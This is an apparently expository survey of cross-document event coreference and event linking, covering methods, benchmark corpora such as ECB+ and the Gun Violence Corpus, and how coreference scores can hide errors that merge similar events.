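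A year later, Bagga and Baldwin, in *Cross-Document Event Coreference* (1999), applied the same method to resignations, espionage cases and elections. The program collected the sentences containing a word such as "resign" or "resignation" and compared them. It did well on resignations and espionage, where the sentence usually names the people and organisations involved. Elections were much harder because they often involve the same candidates, offices, places and arguments about crime and unemployment as the previous election. Often only the year differed, and the program would have had to infer it from phrases such as "last fall's elections". The best score was 71 for elections and 90 for resignations. Bagga and Baldwin suggested comparing the participants and dates directly, so that many shared words would not outweigh one important difference.

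Lee and colleagues resolved entities and events together. One of their examples pairs a report that a suspected Mafia boss "has hanged himself" with another that "Lo Presti had hanged himself". The program first joins the two mentions of hanging because the verb is the same. The boss and Lo Presti then have the same role in the same event, which is evidence that they are the same man. Similarly, two verbs are more likely to be treated as one event if they have the same subject and object. The program recalculates the evidence after every merge. The joint system scored 2.6 points higher on events and 3.4 points higher on entities than a version that used grammatical roles but resolved entities and events separately.

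This is of limited use for telling similar events apart, because the program counted matching arguments but could not record conflicting ones. Two mentions of "shooting" with different victims scored zero for shared victims, which is good evidence of two events. But two mentions that named no victims also scored zero, and that is no evidence either way. The program also relied heavily on wording, giving matching event words a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.19 for a match between the people or things affected.

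The joint method can also let one wrong match lead to another. If two Mafia bosses had hanged themselves in the same week, the shared verb would have counted as evidence that they were the same man. In the invented reports, "police" refers to officers in Providence in one report and Sydney in the other. If both reports were in one group, Lee and colleagues' early matching rules, which rely largely on shared nouns, could easily match the two mentions of "police". The mentions of "said" would then appear to share a speaker, which would be further evidence for merging them.

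Barhom and colleagues replaced the counts with vectors. Their system represents each event mention by its word, its context and four arguments, roughly who acted, who or what was acted on, where and when. If it has already linked an argument to other mentions, it averages their vectors, and it represents a missing argument with zeros. A scorer can therefore learn to treat a pair of different places, such as "Providence" and "Sydney", differently from a pair in which one place is missing. In an ablation test, removing the argument vectors lowered the event score from 79.5 to 78.6, while removing yes-or-no features for shared arguments, which resemble the older counts, lowered it by only 0.1.

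Even so, joint resolution as a whole raised the event score by just one point. It's unclear how far it reduced merge errors, because precision, which falls when a system merges different events, rose on two of the three measures that make up the score and fell on the third.

Barhom and colleagues examined 50 event mentions that the system had put in the wrong cluster. In 22% of these cases, the error arose because different events shared arguments. One example was a pair of earthquake reports that both cited the US Geological Survey, although one quake struck at about 7:30 a.m. and the other at about 9:30. Another 10% came from mistakes about entities, such as treating "Lake County" and "Northern California" as the same place and therefore treating an earthquake in each as one event. A time or place can distinguish similar events only if the program represents it precisely, and an average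 of word vectors may make 7:30 and 9:30 hard to tell apart.

Many mentions also have no arguments nearby. "The shooting" in the tenth paragraph of an article usually comes without a date, a place or a victim's name, because the writer gave them at the start. Of 100 errors that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 17 arose because the system had not found the arguments of event nouns. Before comparing any mentions, Cybulska and Vossen's *"Bag of Events" Approach to Event Coreference* (2015) fills in a template for each document, with five slots for details such as time, place and participants. If the first sentence of an article says that an actress entered rehab on Tuesday and the second says that the centre is in Malibu, both mentions get both details. This works well for an article about one event. In an article about Brown and Bondi, the template would collect two places and two sets of victims,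 and the program would still have to match the victims to the places.

### Scoring both mentions in one pass

Since about 2020, many systems have scored pairs with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. In the version that Ahmed and colleagues used, the program puts markers around the two triggers and joins the two passages into a single input. The network processes them together, so the representation of "shooting" in one passage can depend on the words of the other. A small classifier then takes the vectors for the whole input and for the two triggers, along with the product of the trigger vectors, and gives a score from 0 to 1. Because the result changes slightly with the order of the passages, the program runs both orders and averages them:

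D(A, B) = [CE(A, B) + CE(B, A)] / 2

CE is the score for the two passages in one order. If the Brown passage followed by the Bondi passage scored 0.60, and the reverse order scored 0.30, the system would average the scores to 0.45 and treat the events as different.

Comparing every pair this way takes a lot of computation. A collection with n mentions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 mentions make 499,500 pairs, and in the usual datasets only 5 to 10% of pairs refer to the same event. Ahmed and colleagues first apply a filter that needs little computation. A pair passes if the surrounding sentences share enough words and the triggers meet at least one of three conditions: they have the same dictionary form, one contains the other, or the two words referred to the same event somewhere in the training data. The transformer scores only the pairs that pass, and their number grows roughly in proportion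 to the number of mentions.

The filter doesn't separate similar events, because two reports of different shootings are likely to pass it. It can also cause split errors. If one report says "shooting" and another says "rampage", and those words never referred to the same event in the training data, the program discards the pair without scoring it. The two mentions may still be linked through other mentions.

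The filter does improve the training examples. With random sampling, most negative examples pair obviously different events, such as a shooting and an election, so a network learns little from them about telling two shootings apart. The negatives that pass the filter look like matches. Ahmed and colleagues trained on these and the true matches that also passed, in fairly balanced numbers.

Adding the transformer to the filter raised the score from 76.4 to 80.3 on ECB+ and from 51.8 to 73.7 on the Gun Violence Corpus, a collection of reports on shootings. In the Gun Violence Corpus, the researchers compared only mentions from reports of the same incident. The transformer therefore learned to distinguish, for example, a shooting from the death that followed, but the gain is not strong evidence that the method can tell shootings in different towns apart. Giving the transformer the whole article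 instead of one sentence added only 1.4 points on ECB+ and 1.3 on the Gun Violence Corpus, although the article often contains the date and place missing from the sentence.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that the plural "shootings" pulled separate incidents into one cluster, much as it can mislead an annotator who has to choose between "same" and "different". They suggest checking whether each mention is singular or plural before comparing it with others. Dates also caused trouble, because the transformer needed the publication dates to determine that "Saturday" in one article and "New Year's Day" in another could be the same day.

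### Training systems to rely less on matching words

Mentions of the same event often share a trigger, while most pairs of unrelated mentions don't. A network can therefore score well in training by matching triggers and largely ignoring the arguments. *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this reliance on triggers as the main weakness of current systems. It is especially harmful for similar events, where the triggers match and only the arguments differ.

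One remedy is to change the training data. In *A Rationale-centric Counterfactual Data Augmentation Method for Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution*, Bowen Ding and co-authors (2024) used a language model to create versions of training pairs with altered triggers and context. For the Brown report, one edit might change only the trigger, from "shooting" to "attack", so that the pair still refers to one event although the words no longer match. Another might keep "shooting" but move it to a different university, making it a different event with the same trigger. A network trained on both kinds of edit can no longer get the right answer from the trigger alone. Yao and colleagues object that this approach requires extra labelled data.

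Their own method borrows from the statistics of cause and effect. They treat matching triggers as a confounder, something that influences both how a pair looks to the network and whether its mentions are likely to corefer. The standard correction, called backdoor adjustment, is:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σₜ P(Y | X, T = t) × P(T = t)

Suppose two mentions that name the same city corefer 60% of the time when their triggers (the words that express the events) match and 20% of the time when they don't. If 90% of same-city pairs have matching triggers, their raw rate of coreference is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%. If only half of all pairs have matching triggers, the rate adjusted for triggers is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. The raw rate is 16 points higher because triggers match more often in same-city pairs than in pairs overall, so a system that used it would overestimate how much a shared city proves.

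Yao and colleagues combine this idea with counterfactual versions of each pair, which they compare with the original to estimate how much the trigger influenced the prediction. A separate component makes the network more sensitive to the arguments. The full system scored 88.4 on ECB+ and 85.2 on the Gun Violence Corpus. These scores include many easy pairs, so they are only indirect evidence that the system got better at separating similar events.

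### Using large language models

A large language model can write out the details that a mention lacks. In *Synergetic Event Understanding*, Qingkai Min and co-authors (2024) had such a model summarise the event behind each mention, then trained a smaller model to use the summaries when deciding which mentions corefer. "The shooting" in the second sentence about Brown might become "the shooting at Brown University on Saturday, which killed two students, during a review session". The misleading pair of second sentences would then differ in place, day and victims, as the first sentences do. The combination did better than either model alone, but a summary that wrongly gave the Brown shooting Bondi's death toll would mislead the smaller model.

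Large language models can also generate rationales, which are written explanations of why two mentions do or do not refer to the same event. In *Okay, Let's Do This!* (2024), Abhijnan Nath and co-authors generated such rationales and used them to train smaller models. According to Yao and colleagues, this significantly improved results on ECB+ and the Gun Violence Corpus. A rationale can help with similar events by naming the deciding detail, such as where a shooting happened. Given only the label "different", the smaller model has to learn without that explanation that the place matters more than the word "shooting".

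*TimelineAgent* (Min, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, makes these judgements in separate stages. It uses language models to build timelines from many articles. It selects relevant sentences, finds events, keeps those that fit the user's query, works out their dates and removes any that did not happen. It then decides which mentions corefer, checking first whether two events have compatible types, then whether their participants, other arguments and dates agree. In one example, Steve Jobs "announced" the Lion operating system in October 2010 and "announced" medical leave in January 2011. The system keeps the two mentions apart because both the thing announced and the date differ.

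Min and colleagues replaced each stage's output with correct human annotations to measure how much that stage limited the result. With correct coreference, the score for timelines of crises such as earthquakes and prison escapes rose from 42.9 to 56.1. The score rose from 37.9 to 42.1 for timelines about particular people, companies or products, and from 33.1 to 39.4 for political pledges. Coreference errors therefore lowered scores most in crisis news, where many reports describe similar events within a short period. The scores do not show how many of these errors merged different events and how many split a single event.

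Correct dates also helped, raising the crisis score to 52.4. TimelineAgent works out relative dates from an article's publication date, which can produce errors on pages that editors keep updating, such as Loftus's live page on Bondi. Its dates are also no more precise than a day, so two shootings in one city on the same day would have the same type, place and date. The system would have to separate them by their participants or by clues elsewhere in the text.

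## How well do systems do when the test contains similar events?

A coreference system can score well without being able to separate similar events if its test contains few of them. EventCorefBank (ECB), which Cosmin Bejan and Sanda Harabagiu introduced in 2008, contained few. Later collections contain many more, but merging two similar events lowers a system's score very little under the usual scoring method.

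### From one event per topic to two

ECB consists of 482 news articles on 43 topics, and most topics cover a single event. For example, eight articles report the same murder, and no article reports a different one. Vossen, Ilievski and colleagues point out in *Don’t Annotate, but Validate* that a program could find almost every mention of that murder by searching for the word "murder".

Cybulska (2021), in *Event coreference in the news*, measured how often a collection contains several events of one type:

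referential diversity = 1 − (number of event types / number of events)

Subtracting the ratio of event types to events from 1 gives 0 if every type has only one event, and about 0.67 if there are nine events of three types. ECB has 866 types and 1,043 events, which gives 0.17. Three of its topics are earthquakes, whereas the US Geological Survey's catalogue lists 2,427 earthquakes above magnitude 2.5 for July 2014 alone.

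To make the test harder, Cybulska and Vossen (2014), in *Using a sledgehammer to crack a nut?*, added 502 texts about a second event of the same type for each topic. They searched Google News with descriptions of the original events and picked others that differed in time, place or participants. The enlarged collection is ECB+. These are four of its 43 pairs:

| Event in ECB | Event added in ECB+ |
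|---|---|
| Tara Reid enters a rehab centre in Malibu, 2008 | Lindsay Lohan enters a rehab centre in Rancho Mirage, 2013 |
| Magnitude 6.1 earthquake in Indonesia, 2009 | Magnitude 6.1 earthquake in Indonesia, 2013 |
| The Angels make baseball player Mark Teixeira an eight-year offer, 2008 | The Red Sox make Teixeira an eight-year offer, 2008 |
| Police in San Diego arrest V. Jackson for drunk driving, 2009 | Police in San Diego arrest J. Williams for drunk driving, 2009 |

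The offers to Teixeira and the San Diego arrests are the only pairs whose events share a year. Going by the years in Cybulska's list, four pairs are one year apart, the other 37 are at least two years apart, and the median gap is four years. An article's date would therefore separate the two events in nearly every pair, but a system has to find that date in the text because ECB+ doesn't include publication dates.

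The closest similar events in the collection were included by accident. An article from the original ECB reports two earthquakes near The Geysers in California on the same morning, one of magnitude 2.0 at about 7:30 and one of magnitude 4.4 at about 9:30. These are evidently the quakes that Barhom and colleagues' system confused.

### Corpora with many events of one type

Putting more than two events in each topic would take a lot of work with the usual method, in which annotators read the articles and compare each mention with all the others. Vossen and colleagues avoided most of that work when they built the Gun Violence Corpus (2018) by starting from a list of events, the Gun Violence Archive. This public registry of shootings in the United States records the place and date of each incident, the names and ages of the people involved, and links to news reports. The corpus has 510 articles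 on 241 incidents.

Two linguistics students read each article next to the registry entry for its incident. They marked the words that referred to the incident, chose a type for each (such as firing a gun, hitting someone, injury or death) and selected the victims involved. Software then linked all mentions with the same incident, type and victims. Nobody had to compare articles about different incidents, since separate registry entries are separate events. The students finished in six weeks, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72. For ECB+ it was 0.68. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.)

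The Gun Violence Corpus has 7,298 mentions, and many of them use the same few words. *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* compares collections by how many different events or entities share the same head word, the main word of a mention. The average is 16.48 in the Gun Violence Corpus and 2.22 in ECB+. A system that relies on the word "shooting" should therefore do badly if it has to process all the articles at once.

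About 8% of the mentions refer to an incident other than the one the article is about, for example when a report of a shooting mentions an earlier one nearby. In these passages, there is a particular risk that a system will assign details of one incident to the other. The students labelled these mentions "Other" without recording which incident each one referred to, so the corpus can't be used to test whether a system links them correctly.

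The Football Coreference Corpus (2020) concentrates on such references. Bugert, Reimers and colleagues describe it in *Breaking the Subtopic Barrier in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution*. They collected 451 articles about five tournaments: the men's World Cups of 2010, 2014 and 2018 and the European Championships of 2012 and 2016. They paid online workers to read a sentence in context, with the headline and publication date, and select the matches it mentioned from a list. Five workers judged each sentence, and the work took three weeks and cost $2,800.

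A report on the 2018 final says that Croatia had played extra time in "each of its three previous matches". The workers linked this to the games against Denmark, Russia and England. A program can't make these links by matching words, because the sentence doesn't name the opponents. Of the 217 events in the corpus, 142 have mentions in articles about different matches. ECB+ has about ten such events, and the Gun Violence Corpus has none.

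Football also provides similar events close together in time. In the 2018 World Cup, France beat Belgium in one semi-final on a Tuesday, and Croatia beat England in the other the next day. The previous Saturday, England beat Sweden and Croatia beat Russia in the quarter-finals, so "Saturday's quarter-final" could refer to either match. Readers can tell the matches apart when a report names the teams. No team plays two matches on the same day, so the participants are unusually good evidence here.

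### SemEval-2018 Task 5

In *SemEval-2018 Task 5*, Postma, Ilievski and Vossen (2018) tested systems by having them count incidents. SemEval is a yearly series of shared tests for language software, and this one included questions such as "How many killing incidents happened in 2016 in Columbus, Mississippi?" To answer, a system has to find the relevant articles and work out how many different incidents they describe. Merge errors lower the count, and split errors raise it.

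The organisers set five requirements for each type of event:

1. The data must contain several events of that type.
2. A single document must mention the same event several times.
3. Several documents, written at different times, must describe the same event.
4. The events must be easy to confuse. The causes could be a word with two meanings ("fires a gun" and "fires a worker"), two words for the same act ("kills" and "murders"), or the times, participants and places of the events.
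5. The events must include ones that got little news coverage and involved people who weren't famous.

Most of the articles came from the Gun Violence Archive. The organisers added reports of fires, a few business articles about job losses, and articles on gun violence from outside the archive, so that systems could not simply look up the answers there.

Each question combined one of four event types (killing, injuring, fire or job firing) with two of three details (time, place and participant). The organisers then separated answer incidents, which matched the question completely, from confusion incidents, which matched only part of it. The question about Columbus had three answer incidents. Its confusion incidents included a 2017 killing in Columbus, Mississippi; a 2016 shooting in Columbus, Georgia, that injured one person; and an incident in the right city and year in which nobody died.

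A program generated hundreds of thousands of possible questions in this way. The organisers kept those with many answer and confusion incidents, many articles about them, and ambiguous names such as Wilmington, which could mean the one in California, North Carolina or Delaware. They used articles from 2017 for practice and those from all other years for the test.

| Subtask | What the system must find | Practice questions | Test questions | Average answer in test |
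|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The one incident that matches | 424 | 1,032 | 1 |
| 2 | The number of matching incidents, which may be zero | 469 | 997 | 3.79 |
| 3 | The number of people killed, injured and so on | 585 | 2,456 | 3.66 |

Four teams took part, one of which (NewsReader) included an organiser. The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered with exactly the right number, and a document score for how well it picked out the articles about answer incidents. The document score is an F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen articles that were right) with recall (the share of right articles that were chosen). Unanswered questions count as wrong.

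| System | Documents, subtask 1 | Documents, subtask 2 | Documents, subtask 3 | Exact count, subtask 2 | Exact count, subtask 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEUP | 24.7 | 30.5 | 26.8 | 26.4% | 30.4% |
| NewsReader | 23.8 | 36.9 | 26.8 | 21.9% | 21.1% |
| NAI-SEA | 78.3 | 50.5 | 63.6 | 17.4% | 20.2% |
| ID-DE | 36.7 | 37.2 | 46.3 | 13.7% | 12.9% |
| Baseline | 11.1 | 26.4 | – | 18.3% | – |

NAI-SEA was by far the best at finding the right articles, but in subtask 2 it counted incidents slightly worse than the baseline. This very crude baseline searched for the words in the question and counted each matching article as a separate incident. Questions in subtask 2 had on average 6.64 relevant articles for 3.79 incidents, so a system that found exactly the right articles would still get the number wrong if it couldn't tell which ones described the same incident. Most systems did best when the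 answer was 0 or 1 and got worse as the answer rose.

Some of the wrong counts were far off. FEUP had the most exact answers in subtask 3, yet its root mean square error, an average that gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 479 people. The largest correct answer was 171, so an undercount could be off by at most 171. FEUP must therefore have greatly overcounted on some questions.

A system can also get the right count by mistake, for example by merging two incidents and splitting a third. Two of the teams therefore also submitted the mentions that they thought referred to each event. ID-DE scored 42.8 out of 100 on these and NewsReader 40.0, while a baseline that never linked mentions across articles got 6.5. All of these systems are from 2018, so their scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now, but the task is still one of the few that directly test whether a system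 can count events.

### How a high score can hide a merge error

Coreference scores compare a system's clusters of mentions with the correct clusters. The most common is the CoNLL average, the mean of three F1 scores (MUC, B-cubed and CEAFe). The figure of 79.5 for Barhom and colleagues' system is a CoNLL average.

Suppose a test has 20 events with 5 mentions each, and a system's only mistake is merging two of the events. It produces 18 clusters of 5 mentions and one cluster of 10.

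B-cubed calculates precision and recall for each mention, then averages them. A mention's precision is the share of mentions in its cluster that refer to the same event. This is 1 for the 90 mentions in correct clusters and 0.5 for the 10 in the merged cluster, because half of that cluster is about the other event. The average precision is (90 × 1 + 10 × 0.5)/100 = 0.95. A mention's recall is the share of its event's mentions that the system put in the same cluster, which is 1 for every mention here.

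MUC counts links, and joining 5 mentions takes 4 links, so the correct answer has 20 × 4 = 80 links. The system has 18 × 4 = 72 links in its correct clusters and 9 in the merged one, for a total of 81. Only one link is wrong, so precision is 80/81, or about 0.988, and recall is again 1.

CEAFe pairs each of the system's clusters with at most one correct cluster and adds up the similarities of the pairs. The similarity of two clusters is twice the number of mentions they share, divided by the sum of their sizes. The 18 clusters that the system got right score 1 each. The merged cluster can be paired with only one of its two events, which scores (2 × 5)/(10 + 5) = 0.67, and the other event scores 0.

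The first row of this table shows the resulting F1 scores, and the other rows show the scores for different mistakes on the same 100 mentions.

| Mistake | MUC | B-cubed | CEAFe | CoNLL average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two events merged | 99.4 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 97.5 |
| One mention put with the wrong event | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| All 20 events merged in pairs | 94.1 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 68.4 |
| All 20 events merged into one | 89.4 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 33.3 |

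If the two merged events were the only similar ones in the test, the system failed every time it had to separate similar events but still scored 97.5. Putting one mention with the wrong event lowers the score even less, although that mention could be the one that gives the gunman's location or the number of deaths. A system that merges every event with another gets a MUC score of 94.1, and MUC makes up a third of the average.

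B-cubed precision is the most useful published score for spotting merge errors, but it can't identify them on its own because it also falls when a system confuses a shooting with the death it caused. It gives no extra weight to the event pairs that are hardest to separate.

### The advantage of correct document groups

Scores rise further if the system is told in advance which articles belong together. Cybulska showed this on ECB with a program that linked two mentions whenever their event words had the same dictionary form. Across the whole collection, it had a CoNLL average of 52.5. When it could link mentions only within the correct topic, the average rose to 64.8 and B-cubed precision rose from 59.1 to 92.8. The topic boundaries prevented most of the wrong links without making the program any better at understanding events.

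Arie Cattan and co-authors criticised this practice in *Realistic Evaluation Principles for Cross-Document Coreference Resolution* (2021). They also objected to including singletons (events or entities with only one mention), which inflate the scores because a system gets credit for them without linking the mention to any other.

*Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* (2026) follows the advice on singletons and repeats the word-matching test on many more collections. It combines 12 collections, some of which cover people and places as well as events, in a common format called uCDCR. The baseline groups all mentions that have the same head word, first within the correct subtopic (usually articles about one event) and then within the whole topic if the collection has links between subtopics.

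| Collection | CoNLL average within correct subtopics | CoNLL average within topics |
|---|---|---|
| ECB+ | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Football Coreference Corpus | 64.7 | 41.0 |
| WEC-Eng (events in Wikipedia) | 83.0 | 58.5 |
| Gun Violence Corpus | 52.6 | not measured |

The mean score for the six collections with both results falls from 61.2 to 51.0. The score on the football corpus falls by almost 24 points because all its articles form one topic and many reports of different matches use the same words.

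The score on ECB+ drops by only 1.3 points. This is surprising, because each ECB+ topic combines two similar events and the method has no way of separating events with the same head word. One reason for the small drop is that about two thirds of the mentions in ECB+ are people, places, times and other entities, for which a shared head word can be a good clue. Another is that the wider search also finds some correct links between the two sets of articles.

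The baseline worked within one incident at a time, so its low score on the Gun Violence Corpus did not come from confusing shootings in different towns.

A test can also get harder without having more similar events. In *Diverse Word Choices, Same Reference*, Zhukova, Hamborg and colleagues (2026) re-annotated 25 ECB+ articles with a looser definition of coreference that allowed links between expressions that are related but not identical. The score of the same-head-word baseline fell from 69.9 to 52.9. The new annotation better tests whether a system recognises different wordings, but it can blur the boundaries between events. In the articles about the 2013 earthquake in Indonesia, it groups the people killed and injured in that earthquake with "some 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean", evidently the victims of the 2004 tsunami, so a system that kept the two disasters apart would lose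 points.

### Current scores and results across corpora

The latest broad comparison is by Yao and colleagues (2025). The highest score in their main table is their own system's 88.4 on ECB+, but that run is labelled "Oracle", which normally means the system received some information from the correct answers. Without this help, the same version scored 82.7, and a version built on a different earlier system scored 86.2. The best scores from other researchers' systems are 86.4 on ECB+, which two systems reached, and 85.8 on the Gun Violence Corpus.

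The "Oracle" run also shows that a system can score higher overall while making more merge errors. Its B-cubed recall on ECB+ is 95.7, the highest in the table, but its B-cubed precision is only 79.6. The system Nath and co-authors trained on written explanations has a precision of 91.7 but a lower CoNLL average, 86.4. For someone who mainly wants to keep similar events apart, Nath's system is probably the better choice.

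The scores on the Gun Violence Corpus probably don't measure how well systems tell similar events apart, because Yao and colleagues, like Ahmed and colleagues, seem to have counted only pairs from reports of the same incident. They list just 10,660 cross-document pairs, about 2% of the 507,528 possible pairs among the test portion's 1,008 mentions.

Yao and colleagues also tested two general language models, Llama and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each model read pairs of sentences, with one mention marked in each sentence, and decided whether the two mentions referred to the same event. Llama's CoNLL average fell from 76.6 on ECB+ to 60.0 on the Gun Violence Corpus, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 79.2 to 55.8.

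Llama's MUC score on the Gun Violence Corpus was 88.8, close to the 89.4 that a system would get in the example above by merging all 20 events into one. Its B-cubed precision was 38.1, so on average fewer than four in ten mentions in a cluster referred to the same event. Much of this low precision could come from confusing the parts of one incident, and the models were given only single sentences. Both models are far behind those of 2026, so these results aren't a guide to how current models perform.

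A good score on one collection is also weak evidence of a good score on others. In *Generalizing Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution Across Multiple Corpora*, Bugert, Reimers and Gurevych (2021) noted that researchers had designed, trained and tested every existing system on a single corpus. They compared Barhom and colleagues' neural system with a simpler one of their own on ECB+, the Gun Violence Corpus and a version of the football corpus with individual words marked. The simpler system had lower scores overall but was more consistent. The neural system worked well only on some corpora, because its design depended on features of ECB+. Yao and colleagues list the neural system's B-cubed precision as 76.8 on ECB+ and 66.0 on the Gun Violence Corpus.

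Bugert and colleagues then examined which details their system relied on. On ECB+, the words for the action mattered most. On the other two corpora, the system also needed the participants and the time. This fits how the corpora were built, because when a test has only two events of each type, the action word already rules out most wrong answers. Models trained on one corpus did poorly on the others, and the researchers recommended testing every system on several corpora.

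### How close in time the test events are

None of these collections was designed around events that happen close together, and the gaps between similar events vary a great deal.

| Collection | Similar events | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | Few, as most topics have one event | Two hours for the earthquakes near The Geysers |
| ECB+ | 43 pairs | Median of four years; two pairs share a year |
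| Gun Violence Corpus | 241 shootings | Not reported; the registry gives the day of each |
| SemEval-2018 Task 5 | Several for most questions | Depends on the question, which can specify a day, a month or a year |
| Football Coreference Corpus | Matches in five tournaments | From the same day to about a month within a tournament |

The football corpus comes closest to the situation after the attacks at Brown and Bondi, when reports of both events appeared together and some reports of one attack mentioned the other. But football matches have fixed dates and known participants, and reporters rarely get the score wrong, whereas the early casualty figures from both attacks varied.

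The Gun Violence Archive could supply harder cases. It held about 231,000 incidents since 2012, or roughly 100 a day, when Vossen and colleagues described it. Their corpus uses about one in a thousand of these, so it leaves out nearly all the shootings that happened on the same day as another. A researcher could select pairs from the same day and state, though the archive's dates would not show which shooting came first.

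## How are reports matched to a catalogue of known events?

Event linking compares each mention of an event with a catalogue of events, such as Wikipedia, a newspaper archive or a registry of shootings, whereas event coreference compares mentions with one another. The program either picks the entry for that event or answers that there is none, which researchers call NIL. Linking is easier than coreference if the catalogue already lists two similar events separately, because the program only has to work out which one a report is about. This advantage disappears when one of the events is missing from the catalogue, as an event usually is just after it happens.

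### Finding and ranking candidates

A program can't compare a mention closely with every page in Wikipedia, so most systems first draw up a short list. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Event Linking*, searched about five million English titles with a system called EveLink:

1. A neural network turns the mention, its context and the names around it into a vector. Another does the same for each Wikipedia page, using the title, the first 2,000 characters and the first ten linked phrases. The 100 pages whose vectors fit the mention best become candidates.
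2. A slower network processes the mention and one candidate together and scores the pair, much as a transformer scores two mentions in coreference.
3. The program picks the candidate with the highest score. If its probability is below 50%, the answer is NIL.

Yu and colleagues took their 66,426 training mentions and 19,266 test mentions from links inside Wikipedia, treating the linked words as a mention of the event on the linked page. They also tested the system on opening paragraphs published in *The New York Times* from 1987 to 2006. Paid annotators found a Wikipedia page for 769 of the events mentioned there and none for 993.

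| Test mentions | Correct page chosen |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, all | 82.9% |
| Wikipedia, verbs, with both event and wording seen in training | 91.2% |
| Wikipedia, verbs, with event not seen in training | 78.1% |
| Wikipedia, nouns that look unlike the page title | 75.9% |
| *New York Times*, events that have a page | 15.7% |

The steep drop on news has several causes. For 43% of the news events that had a page, the right page wasn't among the candidates, so no ranking could have found it. Newspapers also report small parts of large events. A report of a contractor wounded by mortar fire in Baghdad belongs under "Iraq War" but shares few details with that page.

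Most confusion between similar events involves events that recur. For example, one passage described a footballer's debut season in 1995 and an award nomination "the following year". EveLink linked the nomination to the 1998 award instead of the 1996 one.

Pratapa, Gupta and Mitamura (2022), in *Multilingual Event Linking to Wikidata*, found the same weakness in a much larger collection, with 1.8 million mentions of 10,947 events in 44 languages. Wikidata is a database that connects the language versions of Wikipedia. The researchers tested only on events that were absent from training, and they kept all editions of a recurring event together, either in training or in testing. The best system linked 89.3% of mentions correctly when the event descriptions were in the language of the mention, and 83.9% when they were all in English. But one system linked a swimmer's race at the 2000 Olympics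 to the same race in 2008, although the passage gave the year.

On 437 mentions from Wikinews, a news site, the best score with descriptions in the same language was 84.4%. Adding each article's headline and publication date improved results by 4 to 12%, which Pratapa and colleagues attribute mainly to the date. A date is very useful for distinguishing Olympics eight years apart, but much less so for two attacks in one weekend. The collection leaves out events with few mentions, and every mention has a correct entry, so a system never has to return NIL.

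### Using a newspaper archive as the catalogue

A newspaper archive covers many events too minor for Wikipedia. *Event Linking* (Nothman, Honnibal and colleagues, 2012) treated the first article to report an event as its catalogue entry. It used the archive of *The Sydney Morning Herald* from 1986 to 2009, and annotators marked newsworthy events in 150 articles from 2009.

One of the articles reports a carjacking and mentions two earlier attacks. On 4 September, three men stabbed a 40-year-old man while trying to steal his car in Auburn. The next day, someone stabbed a 25-year-old woman as she got into her car on Liverpool Road. The annotators linked each stabbing to its own story. They gave the phrase "two stabbings" the separate label MULTIPLE and left it unlinked, which avoids the false merges that plurals cause in coreference.

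Of the 732 mentions of single, previously reported events, 501 had an entry in the archive and 231, almost a third, did not. The right entry was sometimes debatable. Nothman and colleagues ask whether "10 died" should link to a first report that confirmed only nine deaths. A program that required the numbers to match would not link them, although early tolls often change.

A simple word search using the whole article as the query put the right story among the first ten results only 30% of the time, and no search method tested ranked it first more often than that. Adding the date limits that annotators had used raised the share of correct stories found in the first 50 results by 20%. However, half of the linked stories were more than three months older than the article that mentioned them, so a program can't search only recent news.

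### When the second event has no entry

Suppose a linking program had processed a report of the woman's stabbing when the archive contained only the story about the man. The two attacks happened a day apart in the same city, with the same type of weapon, and both victims were in or near a car, so the program might give the man's story a score of 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, it would link the report to the wrong attack. Once the archive included the woman's story, the same program might give that story 0.90 and link the report correctly.

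A higher threshold of 0.7 would prevent this error, but it would also reject correct links for short or vague reports, which often get low scores even when the entry exists. If the catalogue copies details from linked reports into its entries, the first mistake can cause others. The man's entry might gain the woman's age and street, and later reports about her would then match it even better.

A fixed threshold can work poorly, as Yu and colleagues found on the newspaper test. When they allowed NIL answers, EveLink gave one for 93.1% of the verb mentions that had no page, but it linked only 4.6% of those whose events had a page and were new to the system. Its overall accuracy was 55.3%, below the 56.4% (993 of 1,762) that a program would have scored by answering NIL every time.

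Hsu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Argument-Aware Approach To Event Linking*, trained a program to recognise when an event has no entry in the catalogue. They used a language model to rewrite training passages with different participants, times or places, changing Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, for example, into an invasion of France by Korea. The program then learned to answer NIL when given the altered passage and the candidates for the original. The stabbings are a similar case, because the type of event matches and the details don't, but a second stabbing in Sydney is much harder to reject than a Korean invasion of France.

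The system scored 55.4% on the newspaper test, slightly below the score for always answering NIL. Hsu and colleagues reported an improvement of more than 20 points over EveLink because EveLink scored only 32.0% when they ran it, compared with 55.3% in its original paper. Most of the benefit came from training on any examples of missing events at all. Without them, the system scored 27.1%. In a direct comparison, it scored 54.1% when passages were rewritten without marking the details to change, and 55.2% when those details were marked.

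Newer systems score much higher. *SEFEL* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract each event's details, combined them with the mention in one vector, and gave NIL its own vector, scored alongside those of the candidates. It scored 76.9%. *Enhancing Event Candidate Acquisition for Event Linking* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised the score to 79.4% by improving the search for candidates. Four language-model agents collect evidence about time, place, participants and type, and another checks it against the text. A coordinator reviews the candidates found with this evidence and can request another search. In one case, the check removed an unrelated date from the evidence for the phrase "coming war", and World War II, previously missing from the list of 30 candidates, moved to first place.

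A score of 79.4% means about 1,400 correct answers out of 1,762. Even if the system recognised all 993 missing events, it must have linked at least 407 of the other 769 correctly, or 53%. If it linked all 769 correctly, it recognised 631 of the missing events, or 64%. Either way, it is far better than EveLink at handling both kinds of mention together.

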